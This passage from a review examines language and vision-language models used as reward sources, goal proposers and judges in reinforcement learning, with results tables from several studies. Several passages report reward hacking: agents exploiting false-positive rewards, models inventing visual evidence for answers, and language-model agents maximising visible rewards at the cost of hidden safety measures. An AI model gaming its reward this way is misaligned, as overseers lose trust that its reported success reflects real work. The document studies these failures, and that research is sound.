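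The researchers first checked whether these models could recognise failure. They took matching pairs of instructions and recorded behaviour, then spoiled one half of each pair. For example, they played the recording backwards, put "do not" in front of the instruction, swapped the order of two steps, or removed one. The models still gave high scores to the spoiled pairs, which should have scored low. An agent told to pick up a tool and then fix a machine could therefore earn a reward just for picking up the tool.

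They then looked at where agents received rewards during training. In Montezuma's Revenge, agents earned them across large parts of the room, even for falling off cliffs. In the other environments, where the view moves with the agent, the researchers counted the steps between each reward and the moment the agent reached the goal. Rewards that came too early were false positives, which were common. In MiniGrid, the models also missed many real successes, probably because its abstract shapes don't resemble the images they were trained on.

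The agents' scores show the cost. DEIR is a novelty bonus that uses no language, and BiMI is the remedy that the researchers propose.

| Reward added to the task's own | Montezuma's Revenge | MiniGrid | Crafter |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.151 | 24.9 | 16.8 |
| DEIR | 0.174 | 55.5 | 19.7 |
| Pixl2R | 0.142 | 12.4 | 9.4 |
| ELLM− | 0.150 | 19.4 | 10.8 |
| ELLM− and DEIR | 0.178 | 30.9 | 11.8 |
| ELLM− with BiMI | 0.156 | 33.6 | 9.4 |
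| ELLM− with BiMI, and DEIR | 0.279 | 56.2 | 13.1 |

Both language-based rewards did worse than no added reward at all, though in Montezuma's Revenge the differences were tiny.

The researchers compared the two kinds of error by simulating them with a perfect sub-goal detector. In one version, they removed a percentage of the correct rewards. In the other, they kept every correct reward and added a small false reward of 0.1, given once, at the same percentage of locations on the map. Agents performed worse with the false rewards than with the missing ones.

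False rewards can mislead an agent by inflating its estimate of a state's value. Suppose reaching the goal is worth 1 and the discount factor is 0.99. If a false reward leads the agent to treat an instruction as complete and the goal as 20 steps away, it values its state at 0.82. If it must go back and carry out the instruction properly, the goal is 60 steps away and the state is worth 0.55. The agent learns to seek out a state that is worse than it seems. A missed reward makes a good state look ordinary, which slows learning but doesn't draw the agent toward any particular state.

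The paper also gives a mathematical argument that false positives raise an upper limit on how far the agent can fall short of the best policy, while missed rewards leave this limit unchanged. This shows that false positives can do more harm than missed rewards, but not that they always do. A weakness of the simulation is that equal error percentages can mean different numbers of errors. In a level with 10 sub-goals and 1,000 locations, 10% means one missing reward but 100 false ones. The paper adds that its tasks were extremely sparse, which may exaggerate the effect.

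Besides its strict threshold and single payment per instruction, BiMI reduces the reward for instructions that the model seems to detect all the time:

$$r = \max\big(\mathbf{1}[\text{similarity} \ge \hat q] - p(l),\; 0\big)$$

The threshold $\hat q$ comes from examples of real success, and $p(l)$ is the share of recent steps on which instruction $l$ appeared complete. If "climb the ladder" seems complete on 40% of steps, its reward falls from 1 to 0.6. Combined with DEIR, this reward worked well in Montezuma's Revenge and did slightly better than DEIR alone in MiniGrid. In Crafter, agents still did better without any reward from the vision-language model.

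ELLM's agents were less affected by a faulty captioner, but in those experiments the simulator had already filtered out failed actions. Most of the errors in *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* come from situations in which nothing had succeeded.

### A study that found no reward hacking

In *Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards*, Baumli, Baveja and colleagues (2023) saw no reward hacking within their training budget. They used only rewards from CLIP models to train agents to find, lift and move objects in a simulated house, or to open apps on a simulated Android device. The true success rate rose with the CLIP reward, though the two never matched exactly.

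Their reward makes the possible goals compete with one another. If $s_g$ is the similarity between the image and goal $g$, then

$$p_g = \frac{e^{s_g/\tau}}{\sum_{g'} e^{s_{g'}/\tau}}$$

The agent receives a reward of 1 if $p_g$ exceeds a threshold, and 0 otherwise. The temperature $\tau$ controls how much small differences in similarity affect $p_g$. For example, the two goals might be lifting a red cup and lifting a blue cup, with $\tau = 0.01$. If the image has a similarity of 0.30 to the first goal and 0.28 to the second, the first has a probability of 0.88. If both similarities are 0.30, each goal has a probability of 0.5, and with a threshold of 0.6 the agent would receive no reward. A threshold on similarity alone, if set below 0.28, would reward either goal in both cases.

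Each episode also ended as soon as the agent received a reward, so the agent could not collect false rewards repeatedly. Both features could partly explain the difference from *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards*, as could the tasks, which were shorter and depended on a visible end state.

The two studies also define reward exploitation differently. Baumli and colleagues looked for a point at which the true reward drops while the model's reward keeps rising. An agent that steadily earned undeserved rewards without getting worse would not meet this definition. Their result is good evidence that rewards from a model can work, but it does not show what would happen with longer training.

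### Robots that succeed only according to the model

Newer vision-language models can still reward failed attempts. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026) used Qwen3-VL-8B, an open-weight model, to judge videos of a simulated robot arm. In five training runs on a task that required placing a nut on a peg, the model's reward rose but the robot never completed the task. The model often indicated success too early, for instance when the robot had only picked up the object.

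Their remedy, Demo2Reward, rewrites the instruction given to the judge before the agent starts training:

1. Collect a few demonstrations, between 3 and 10, and label the moments of success.
2. Cut each demonstration off at every possible step, which gives many clips of unfinished attempts.
3. Show a second vision-language model some of the judge's mistakes and ask it for a better instruction.
4. Keep the new instruction if it scores higher on the clips, and repeat 100 times.

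The score is the share of failures that the judge correctly rejects, plus 0.01 times the share of successes that it correctly accepts. It therefore treats false rewards as far worse than missed ones. On a task of picking up a can and placing it, the original instruction and the best new one gave these results:

| Instruction | False rewards among failures | Successes recognised | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
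| Original | 26.1% | 100% | 0.749 |
| Optimised | 0% | 68.8% | 1.007 |

An instruction that made the judge reject everything would be useless but would still score 1.000, almost as high as the optimised one. Gumbsch and colleagues found that the search could get stuck on such instructions, so they ran it ten times for each task and kept the best result. The 0% error rate was also measured on the same demonstrations that guided the search, so the rate in new situations could be higher.

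The stronger evidence is that agents learned better, with the new instructions raising success rates in simulation by up to 40%. On a real robot learning to put a lid on a pot, agents trained with the optimised judge did about as well as agents trained with a hand-written success test. The agents succeeded even though the judge missed nearly a third of the successes in the can task, which supports the view that missed rewards are less harmful than false ones.

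### Asking the model more than once

Demonstrations aren't always available. Lin, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating Noisy Feedback*, tried to reduce the effect of errors by using disagreement between a language model's own answers. The model compares two consecutive states and says which is closer to the goal. As in Motif, a small network learns a score $\sigma$ for each state from these comparisons. But where Motif uses the score itself as the reward, Lin and colleagues use the change in score:

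$$r_t = \sigma(s_t) - \sigma(s_{t-1})$$

If the model picks the later state in a share $c$ of its answers, training moves the later state's score minus the earlier state's score towards $\ln\frac{c}{1-c}$. This target is 2.20 for $c = 0.9$, 0.41 for $c = 0.6$ and 0 for $c = 0.5$. The reward therefore shrinks towards zero as the model's answers become less consistent, so the agent loses guidance rather than being misled.

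Rewarding differences also stops the agent from gaining reward by going in circles, as with the potentials described earlier. But the guarantee that the best policy stays the same does not apply here, since these agents had no extrinsic reward. Lin and colleagues still needed a per-step penalty or a discount to prevent reward hacking.

One study tested four language models from 2023 and 2024 in grid worlds, where the researchers could check which of two states was better. Random guessing would be right half the time.

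| Model | No locked doors | One locked door | Two locked doors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | 69% | 54% | 58% |
| Mixtral | 76% | 65% | 60% |
| Llama 3, 70 billion parameters | 93% | 89% | 90% |
| GPT-4 | 100% | 98% | 99% |

With one answer per comparison, agents guided by the two weaker models failed whenever there was a locked door. Asking Mixtral five times per comparison sped up training and raised returns. In a simulation with two locked doors, ten answers per comparison were enough for nearly optimal behaviour, even when the answers were only 60% accurate.

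That last result depends on the errors being random. With ten independent answers that are each right 60% of the time, the majority is right in 63% of cases, tied in 20% and wrong in 17%, compared with 40% wrong for a single answer. But if a model misunderstands the task, it may give the same wrong answer ten times, and the method will treat the error as a confident judgement.

One of the robot tasks suggests that this happens in practice. The prompt for Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, asked the models to compare its speed in the two states. Lin and colleagues think the weaker models encouraged it to go faster and faster, when it should have moved forward without falling. With these models, the new method did worse than using the scores directly as rewards. Repeating the questions reduces random noise, but finding a consistent error requires an outside check, such as labelled demonstrations.

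### Rewards written as code

A language model can also write the reward as a computer program. The program then runs at every step at almost no cost, and people can read it. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, had GPT-4 do this for simulated robots:

1. GPT-4 reads the task description and the simulator's code, and writes 16 reward functions.
2. A separate agent trains on each one.
3. A fixed measure of success picks the best function.
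4. GPT-4 receives that function, along with a record of how each part of its reward changed during training, and writes 16 new versions.

After five rounds, the best reward function beat the one written by human experts on 83% of 29 tasks. When GPT-4 received only the overall success measure, without the record of the reward's separate parts, the average score on one group of tasks fell by 28.6%.

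*Eureka* generated 400 reward functions for each task, using five searches with five rounds of 16 candidates each, while the human experts' functions did not go through this search. The results therefore show what a large automated search can achieve, rather than how good GPT-4's first attempt is. The search also needs a reliable measure of success. In a running task, a large majority of people preferred an agent that had learned from written human feedback to the one from the automatic search. The preferred agent ran a little slower but more steadily.

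Reward code can run without errors and still reward the wrong thing. *Foundation-Model-Assisted Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a review, gives the example of a program that mixes up the direction of an axis. The review recommends testing a reward on an agent trained to maximise it, because a reward can match the real aim on ordinary behaviour but stop matching it once an agent looks for ways to increase the reward.

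### What goes wrong in generated rewards

Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, applied such a test to rewards written by Claude Haiku 4.5, mainly in MiniGrid. They found two common faults:

- **Reward flooding.** Small payments at every step outweigh the reward for finishing. One function paid 0.02 for each step forward, so 50 steps earned as much as a reward of 1 for reaching the goal. The agent walked in circles and finished the task in only about 5% of episodes.
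- **Misunderstood interfaces.** The program misuses the environment's code, for instance by confusing the numbers that stand for different actions.

Rewards that were too small to have any effect were rarer.

To repair these faults, Wang and colleagues trained an agent for 500 episodes on each new reward and ran simple checks. A high reward with a success rate under 20% triggered a warning about reward hacking. If both were very low, a different warning indicated that the reward might be too weak. Haiku used the results to rewrite the function, up to three times. A new agent then trained for 3,000 episodes.

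| Task | No added reward | First attempt | After refinement | Written by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey-8×8 | 2.3% | 58.3% | 97.6% | 100% |
| KeyCorridor | 11.7% | 31.2% | 86.7% | 29.2% |
| UnlockPickup | 0.1% | 15.8% | 24.3% | 18.9% |
| LavaGap | 64.4% | 38.2% | 54.4% | 63.1% |
| FourRooms | 27.2% | 19.9% | 23.3% | 17.7% |

In DoorKey-8×8, the success rate was 2.3% with no added reward, 58.3% with Haiku's first attempt, and 97.6% after refinement. In KeyCorridor, refinement raised it from 31.2% on the first attempt to 86.7%, with a standard deviation of 28.5 percentage points between runs. In LavaGap and FourRooms, agents did best without any added reward.

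Extra training time does not explain the large gains. Given as many episodes in total as the refined version, agents without an added reward reached only 4.7% in DoorKey-8×8 and 12.9% in KeyCorridor. To find out what did, the researchers changed the feedback that Haiku received:

| Feedback to Haiku | DoorKey-8×8 | KeyCorridor |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate and reward only | 68.6% | 11.5% |
| The same, plus a general list of common faults | 87.6% | 70.7% |
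| The same, plus specific warnings | 97.6% | 86.7% |

In KeyCorridor, most of the improvement came with the general list, which needs no diagnosis. The further gain from specific warnings was too uncertain to distinguish from chance.

The warnings could also be wrong. When Wang and colleagues switched off the reward-hacking warning, success in KeyCorridor rose from 71% to 100%, though with only three runs. This check can't distinguish an agent that has started to earn sensible bonuses but has not yet finished the task from one that is walking in circles.

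### False alarms in MuJoCo

The same warning failed more clearly in MuJoCo, a physics simulator used for robot tasks. HalfCheetah and Hopper reward an agent continuously for moving forward and have no finish line, so their success rate was always zero, while the reward in HalfCheetah was around 2,000. The warning for reward hacking appeared in every round, and Haiku responded by removing useful parts of the reward.

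Wang and colleagues then replaced the check with one based on whether returns were rising or falling. This stopped the false alarms but brought no reliable gain. In HalfCheetah, the refined reward produced an average return of 2,215, compared with 2,190 for Haiku's first attempt. In Hopper, it produced 472, while agents that trained longer on the standard reward reached 882.

Results were somewhat better on two tasks where a robot arm has to reach a target. In the easier task, Haiku's first attempt raised success from 65.0% to 77.0%, and refinement didn't raise it further. In the harder task, refinement raised success from 6.5% to 12.8%.

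Another experiment helps explain why refinement worked better in MiniGrid. The researchers trained agents on every combination of five reward functions and five random seeds. In DoorKey-8×8, the choice of reward function accounted for an estimated 96% of the variation in results. In Hopper, it accounted for an estimated 7%, so even a perfect method for correcting rewards could have improved results only slightly. Both estimates are rough, especially Hopper's, which could plausibly be anywhere from 0 to 63%.

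### Larger models as a cure

Larger models make fewer mistakes as judges. Baumli and colleagues found that CLIP models with 1.4 billion parameters gave more accurate rewards than ones with 200 million, and that agents trained on the more accurate rewards performed better. In the grid worlds of Lin and colleagues, GPT-4's answers were so accurate that there was little noise to remove.

For reward code, the evidence is more mixed. Wang and colleagues gave three models a full description of the interface and a list of common faults, and compared their first attempts with refined versions:

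| Model | DoorKey-8×8, first attempt | Refined | KeyCorridor, first attempt | Refined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 79.2% | 94.6% | 52.1% | 46.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 91.1% | 99.9% | 84.2% | 99.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99.5% | 99.6% | 62.7% | 77.9% |

The two stronger models wrote better first attempts on average, but better instructions also helped. Haiku's first attempt in DoorKey-8×8 had reached only 58.3% with the basic prompt, and with the full description none of the three models' accepted functions misused the interface. Results varied so much between runs that none of the six gains or losses from refinement was statistically significant. Generating several rewards, keeping the best and revising it did at least as well as the diagnostic method, given the same number of queries and episodes.

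Some errors don't depend on the judge's ability. *Foundation-Model-Assisted Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning* points out that a larger model cannot recover information that is missing from its input. A single image of a robot in the right position, for example, may not show that it is moving too fast to stay there. A better judge would not have fixed the success check in the Oracle task either, because the flaw was in the environment.

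Two studies from 2026 tested larger trained models instead of larger judges. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained models with 2 to 32 billion parameters to answer questions about images. Some learned to give the right answer while inventing the visual evidence for it. Larger models did this kind of thing less, but increasing their size did not eliminate it.

*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) placed language models in text versions of small grid worlds, each with a visible reward and a hidden measure of safe behavior. Models of every size tested, from 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, earned high visible rewards while doing worse on the hidden measure, and reinforcement learning widened the gap. The models were competent enough at the start to find a strategy that earned high visible rewards, and they settled on it before discovering a safer one.

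## Where suggestion gives way to judging, task-setting and action

The harm a language model's mistake can do depends on where the model's output enters training. If an embedding makes two different rooms look alike, the agent loses interest in the second room too soon. If the model scores a failure as a success, the agent may learn to repeat that failure.

### Five roles for a pretrained model

In the most limited role, the model represents states by turning captions or images into embeddings, and a fixed formula turns the embeddings into a novelty bonus. A model can also propose goals, while a separate test checks whether the agent has reached them. A model that judges outcomes rates what the agent has done, compares two results, or writes code that does the rating.

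In some systems, a language model sets the whole training task. It gives the agent an instruction for each attempt, and the reward depends on how well the agent carries it out. ELLM's goals, by contrast, prepare the agent for a task that people choose later. A language model can also choose the actions itself. In *SIMA 2*, Google DeepMind's SIMA Team (2025) used Gemini models to set tasks, judge attempts and act.

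| Method | Role of the pretrained model | What it produces |
|---|---|---|
| Lang-NGU, LSE-NGU (Tam and colleagues) | Represents states | Embeddings of captions or images |
| ELLM, DLLM | Proposes goals | Short texts such as "chop tree" |
| LgTS, SCOPE, MIRA, STO-RL | Proposes sub-goals | Plans, or programs that divide up a task |
| GPT-3 as a reward (Kwon and colleagues) | Judges outcomes | Yes or no for a whole episode |
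| Motif, ONI | Judges outcomes | Preferences or labels for game messages |
| SENSEI | Judges outcomes | Preferences between images |
| Eureka | Judges outcomes through code | Reward functions |
| MaestroMotif | Judges outcomes and chooses skills | Preferences, and programs that switch between skills |
| SIMA 2, when improving itself | Sets tasks, judges outcomes and acts | Instructions, scores, and key presses |
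| GLANCE | Acts | Actions, with a prediction of what comes next |

Tam and colleagues' encoders do not generate anything. An embedding records only what a scene resembles, not whether it is good or bad. The novelty formula determines what to reward.

IGE-LLMs would be harder to place in the table. GPT-4 rates each available action, which is a form of judging, but if the agent always took the highest-rated action, GPT-4 would in effect be choosing its actions.

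### How surveys divide the same methods

*The Evolving Landscape of LLM- and VLM-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) sorts methods by whether the model serves as agent, planner or reward. Pternea, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *The RL/LLM Taxonomy Tree*, first sort methods by whether reinforcement learning helps the language model or the reverse. They divide methods in which a language model helps train an agent by whether it contributes to the reward, the goal or the policy. A third class covers systems that combine a language model with separately trained skills. Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Survey on Large Language Model-Enhanced Reinforcement Learning*, use four roles: information processor, reward designer, decision-maker and generator.

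The table compares four methods, including SayCan, a 2022 robot system not discussed earlier. SayCan's language model proposes next steps, and a learned estimate of success determines which one the robot takes.

| Method | *The Evolving Landscape of LLM- and VLM-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* | Pternea and colleagues | Cao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 as a reward | Reward | Reward | Reward designer |
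| Eureka | Reward | Reward | Reward designer |
| ELLM | Reward, with planning as a second label | Goal | Cited in the introduction, without a role |
| SayCan | Planner | Separately trained models combined | Decision-maker |

All three agree on models that hand out rewards directly. They differ over ELLM because its language model writes goals, but what reaches the agent is a reward. Both descriptions are accurate. (Pternea and colleagues also name GPT-2 as ELLM's language model, which is a mistake. Du and colleagues used Codex and a version of GPT-3.)

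Sub-goals can also be classified in different ways. Cao and colleagues discuss a Minecraft method in which a language model writes a hypothetical sequence of sub-goals for crafting an item, and the agent corrects the sequence through play. They classify the method as a "generator" because they treat the sequence as a model of how the world works. Under the five roles above, it would be a proposal of sub-goals.

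Only Cao and colleagues have a category for representing states, which they call the information processor. It includes frozen encoders, but these provide input to the agent's policy, whereas Tam and colleagues use their encoders only to compute the bonus.

None of the three surveys has a category for language models that set the whole training task. In LMA3, a 2023 system, GPT-3.5 both supplies goals and evaluates the agent's performance. *The Evolving Landscape* classifies LMA3 under planning and does not place MaestroMotif in any of its three categories. All three surveys appeared before SIMA 2, when few systems gave a model this much control.

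### Advice and verdicts

The disagreement over ELLM matters because people tend to worry less about a model that gives advice than about one that evaluates. While the task provides its own reward, a bad suggestion wastes some exploration, but the agent can still discover what the task rewards. When the model's evaluation is the only reward, the agent is trained to maximize that evaluation even if it is wrong.

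The task's reward protects the agent only if the bonus for following suggestions is small enough. Suppose the agent in the two-room grid can reach the goal square in 20 steps. A language model has suggested touching a certain corner, which is useless. The agent can do this at step 5, but the detour delays the goal square until step 30. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the returns are:

| Reward for the goal square | Bonus for the corner | Return, direct route | Return, with the detour |
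|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.82 | 0.93 |
| 0 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.05 |

With the small bonus, the best policy ignores the suggestion, but with the larger one it takes the detour every time, even though the task still gives its own reward. MIRA and IGE-LLMs avoid this by shrinking the model's influence as training goes on. Without a reward for the goal square, even a tiny bonus makes the detour worthwhile.

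A task reward also helps little if the agent can't ignore the suggestion. SCOPE's agents were rewarded for the final item, yet they did far worse with wrong sub-goals than with no sub-goals. A task reward doesn't help either if it is faulty, as in the Oracle task.

During ELLM's pretraining, Codex only made suggestions and never evaluated an outcome, but its suggestions were already the objective because they alone determined which outcomes were rewarded. The agent received as much reward for attacking a plant as for chopping a tree, and none for making a wooden pickaxe. It had no other source of reward from which to learn that this was wrong.

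The once-per-episode rule and the later tasks' own rewards, rather than Codex's role as an adviser, limited the damage. If Du and colleagues had used the pretrained agent directly, Codex's omissions would have carried over in full.

Choosing which outcomes deserve a reward and judging whether one of them has happened are separate problems, and the systems below handle them in different ways. In the versions described here, the agent receives no other reward for the task.

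| System | What determines which outcomes deserve a reward | What determines whether they happened |
|---|---|---|
| ELLM in pretraining | Codex | Captions and SentenceBERT |
| Motif without the game's score | Llama 2 | The game's own messages |
| GPT-3 as a reward | The user's description | GPT-3 |
| SIMA 2 with its task setter | Gemini | Gemini |

By this standard, Motif is closer to ELLM than the word "judge" suggests. Llama 2 rates opening a door as progress, but the game determines whether the door opened, so Llama 2 cannot reward an event that never took place. In the work of Kwon and colleagues, the user sets the aim and GPT-3 judges whether the agent met it, and that judgment can be wrong.

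In SIMA 2, Gemini both sets the agent's tasks and judges its attempts from video. People still influence both through the prompts, but if Gemini sets a poor task or misjudges a video, no simulator or game score corrects the error during training.

### SIMA 2 sets, scores and attempts its own tasks

Earlier systems had given language models part of this job. OMNI, from 2023, used a language model to pick tasks that the agent could learn from and that people would find interesting. Its successor, OMNI-EPIC, also had the model write the training environments as code. SIMA Team cites both, along with ELLM, as earlier work on choosing tasks or defining rewards.

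The SIMA 2 agent is a version of Gemini Flash-Lite, a small, fast model. It receives video of the game but no hidden information from it, and writes text that a program converts into key presses and mouse movements.

SIMA Team first trained the agent on recordings of people playing games. In some recordings, one person watched the screen and gave instructions while another played. The agent then practised by reinforcement learning on tasks whose success could be checked automatically. All of this training took place in games other than the one the team used for the main self-improvement test.

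In that test, Gemini took over the instructor's job:

1. A Gemini model, the task setter, writes an instruction that the agent can probably achieve from its current situation.
2. The SIMA 2 agent attempts it.
3. A separate Gemini model receives the video and scores the attempt from 0 to 100. A score of 50 or more counts as success.
4. The agent trains on the scored attempts, and the results go back to the task setter, which can then concentrate on weak skills.

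The scoring instructions cover whether the agent completed the task and whether it avoided unnecessary actions. SIMA Team adjusted the instructions on a small set of attempts until the scores agreed with people's preferences between pairs of videos. The reward therefore relies on a small amount of human judgement, but that judgement affects every score.

The game was ASKA, in which the player builds a Viking village. SIMA Team first tested the scoring without the task setter, using a fixed list of tasks such as gathering berries, opening a workshop menu and putting out a campfire. The agent at first scored above 50 on fewer than a quarter of the tasks. After several rounds of practice, it scored above 50 on all of them and averaged higher than people who had played ASKA for several hours.

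This does not show that the agent plays better than those people. Gemini scored both, but only the agent had trained on Gemini's scores, so any quirk in the scoring would favour it. An experienced player who looked around before picking up the sticks might also lose points for unnecessary actions. For other tests in ASKA, SIMA Team detected success automatically from text on the screen. Such a check would have been more convincing here because it would not have depended on the model that supplied the reward.

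The test of the full system is better evidence. With the task setter choosing what to practise, the agent learned to use ASKA's crafting menu, which had given it trouble because it looks so different from the menus in its training games. People then instructed the agent step by step through the game's sequence of buildings and tools. Within an hour it built a shelter, and it got much further than the original SIMA 2 agent. Anyone can check in the game whether the shelter was built, so this result doesn't depend on Gemini's scores. But it is only one demonstration, and because people gave the instructions, it doesn't show that the agent could plan the sequence alone.

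SIMA Team also used automatic checks to compare people and agents before any self-improvement. People who had never played the games succeeded on about 32% of 25 tasks in ASKA and 19% of 16 tasks in Minecraft. SIMA Team concludes that the agent was approaching the level of a first-time player, but warns against drawing strong conclusions from the comparison. People often failed because they ran out of time, while the agent failed because it explored badly.

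In a further experiment, another model, Genie 3, also generated the world, producing realistic scenes that respond to keyboard and mouse. SIMA 2 practised in city scenes, on tasks such as finding a lollipop in a sweet shop, and improved on nearly all of them, often by 25 points or more. It also improved on most tasks in natural landscapes, where it had not practised. This suggests that the agent learned something more general than the practice tasks. However, Gemini again gave the scores, and the tasks mainly involved finding and reaching things, which is among the easiest kinds of task to judge from a video.

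SIMA Team lists several remaining weaknesses. The agent struggles with long tasks that require many steps of reasoning and checks on its own progress. It has a short memory, because a longer one would slow its reactions. It also has difficulty with precise control and with reliably perceiving complex 3D scenes. Long tasks affect the training method too, since the scoring model has more to follow and more chances to miss a failed step.

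### Why not let the language model play?

Gemini can set tasks and score them, but it plays poorly without training on gameplay. SIMA Team tested Gemini models that had received no such training. Across the ten training environments, Flash-Lite succeeded on 3.2% of tasks and the larger Gemini Pro on 7.0%, despite considerable work on the prompts. After training on gameplay, the SIMA 2 agent came close to human performance in these environments.

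In *On the Modeling Capabilities of Large Language Models for Sequential Decision Making*, Klissarov, Hjelm and colleagues (2024) compared using a language model as a player with using one as a source of rewards. They tested both on web tasks, Wordle, NetHack and a simulated robot arm. The player was GPT-4o, which received examples of good play, reasoned step by step and criticised its own plans. The smaller open models Llama 3 and PaliGemma provided the only reward for a separate agent.

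GPT-4o matched the trained agents on the web tasks and did poorly elsewhere, but the comparison is uneven because only the reward-trained agents could practise. On this evidence, a language model's knowledge may be more useful for rewarding an agent that practises than for choosing actions directly, though a language model given the same practice might play just as well.

Klissarov and colleagues suspected that GPT-4o could not predict the effects of its actions. They tested whether it could tell the true next observation from a random one, and the true action from a random one. It did relatively poorly on both. When it had to write out the next observation, it was right 65% of the time on web pages, 28% in Wordle and never in NetHack.

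A judge needs much less of this knowledge, because it can recognise an open door as progress without knowing which sequence of keys opens it. The size of the actions also matters. On a web page, one action might be "click this button", which is close to ordinary language, while a robot arm needs many small movements. Larger actions may be why GPT-5 could make progress in NetHack with ready-made skills. SIMA 2's percentages are for untuned models from 2025, and newer ones may do better, especially with larger actions.

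The comparison also covered four ways to get a reward out of a model:

- **Preferences.** The model compares two observations, as in Motif. This was the only method that worked in every setting.
- **Scores.** The model gives each observation a number. This did nearly as well on the web tasks but much worse in NetHack.
- **Code.** The model writes a reward function. Success depended on how much information it received. In one test on images, GPT-4o's code led to 0% success without expert demonstrations and 79% with them.
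- **Embedding similarity.** A program compares each observation with a description of the goal. This did worst overall.

Klissarov and colleagues cite ELLM as an example of the last method, but their version used one fixed description per task and did not propose goals. Its poor result is stronger evidence against using similarity as the complete reward than against ELLM.

Agents trained on the model's preferences averaged 89.93 across the four settings, compared with 86.3 for agents trained on human-designed rewards. The robot arm's score in that average comes from a model with extra training. The original model's preferences had led to only 15% success on one of the arm's tasks, and training on about 100 captioned images was enough to improve the result considerably.

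A model that judges play by what it has read about a game can also be confidently wrong when the rules differ. Klissarov and colleagues changed the meaning of Wordle's colours and called the result Eldrow. The reward from the model's preferences matched the value of near-optimal play almost perfectly in ordinary Wordle, but very poorly in Eldrow.

In a small grid with a key, a door and a goal, the reward from the language model's preferences rose when the agent picked up the key and when it opened the door, although nobody had listed these as sub-goals. A model used as a judge can therefore do some of a planner's work if the question is suitable. The agent also learned in a fraction of the steps it needed with the sparse reward alone.

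Klissarov and colleagues got exploration in NetHack comparable to Motif's without counting repeated messages, as Motif does. They showed a language model two sequences of observations and told it to avoid repetition. This worked only when the model kept judging new play during training and the reward took past observations into account. Performance collapsed when the judgements were collected beforehand.

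Training a language model to act can weaken its other abilities. When Klissarov and colleagues trained PaliGemma on expert actions for the robot arm, any significant gain in the task came with the loss of its earlier abilities. SIMA Team reduced this problem by mixing gameplay with ordinary Gemini training data, but the SIMA 2 agent still scored 8.4% lower than the original model on a programming test, 15.4% lower on competition mathematics and 19.5% lower on graduate-level science questions. SIMA Team calls these reductions modest, but losing nearly a fifth on the science questions is noticeable for a model that is supposed to reason about its actions.

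SIMA Team instead divided the work, connecting Gemini Pro to the SIMA 2 agent, which handled the keyboard and mouse. Gemini Pro periodically reviewed the recent video, gave the agent an instruction in words, and wrote a summary for its own next turn to serve as a longer memory. In one demonstration, the pair built a campfire by following a multi-step diagram. Gemini Pro's instructions work like the sub-goals in earlier methods, but they guide the agent while it plays, not only during training. SIMA Team gives examples but no success rates, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

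### When the learner is a language model

In GLANCE and much other recent work, the agent that learns from intrinsic rewards is itself a language model. Zheng, Mo and colleagues' phone agents similarly receive rewards for intermediate steps. A language model starts with common-sense knowledge of things like doors and kitchens, so exploration might seem less of a problem.

In *Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents*, Dupty, Goh and colleagues (2026) report that their agents often repeated an action that had just failed, or went back and forth between the fridge and the microwave until they ran out of steps. A model that assigns high probability to a wrong action is unlikely to try anything else.

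Their remedy is a small penalty for repeated text. The intrinsic reward is $-c$ if the text the agent receives after an action has already appeared in the same episode, and 0 otherwise. They set $c$ to one fortieth of the reward for success, so ten repeats subtract a quarter of that reward before any further weighting.

In an episode of $L$ observations, of which $K$ are distinct, the total is

$$R^{int} = -c\,(L - K)$$

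Among episodes of equal length, the agent is penalized least when it sees the most different things. But it gets no bonus for novelty, so it has no reason to extend an episode just to see more. The positive count bonus of Forbes and colleagues did give agents that reason. Some repeats are necessary, such as returning to a sink to wash a knife, and a small penalty keeps them worthwhile.

Dupty and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in text, and WebShop, a simulated online shop:

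| Training method | ALFWorld success | WebShop success |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 54.4% | 51.5% |
| GiGPO | 86.7% | 65.0% |
| ProxMO | 90.6% | 67.1% |
| PPO with the penalty | 94.0% | 78.3% |

GiGPO and ProxMO are recent methods that improve credit assignment. The first three rows come from earlier papers, so differences in training could explain some of the gap. For a fairer test, Dupty and colleagues trained two agents for 100 steps with identical settings except for the penalty. In rooms that neither agent had seen in training, the penalised agent had a smaller share of repeated observations (36.6% against 61.8%), found the object it needed in more episodes (85.9% against 64.8%), and succeeded considerably more often. This is good evidence that the penalty works, although each version was trained only once.

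The check for repeats looks for exact text matches, which works in ALFWorld because the same situation always produces the same sentence. If the observations included a clock, each one would be new and the penalty would never apply, which is a text version of the noisy TV problem. Dupty and colleagues suggest comparing embeddings here instead. They also expect larger models to get stuck less often, so the gain may shrink as models grow.

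Here the language model acts and a one-line rule supplies the intrinsic reward, the reverse of the usual arrangement. The rule doesn't distinguish useful new observations from useless ones, so the task's own reward has to guide the model.

### What people can inspect

People learn almost nothing from reading an embedding's numbers, but they can check which captions or images have similar embeddings to see whether the bonus treats a full cup and an empty one as the same. Errors in the captions themselves are easier to find because people can read them.

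Goals are much easier to inspect. A reader can quickly spot bad goals in a list, but only someone who knows the game will notice a missing one, such as the wooden pickaxe. A reader can also check the order of the steps in a plan.

People can read individual verdicts, but a single run can produce far too many to read them all. A practical check is to compare a sample with people's answers and look at the highest and lowest scores, where some of Motif's mistakes were easy to see. For SIMA 2, people can read the scoring instructions and watch a video alongside its score. This can expose a false success, though the score gives little indication of what the model misread.

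Reward code is the most transparent form of judging. Cao and colleagues point out that it sets out the calculation step by step, so people can evaluate and improve it. But a reader can understand every line and still miss how an agent will exploit the code as a whole, as with the small per-step rewards that caused reward flooding.

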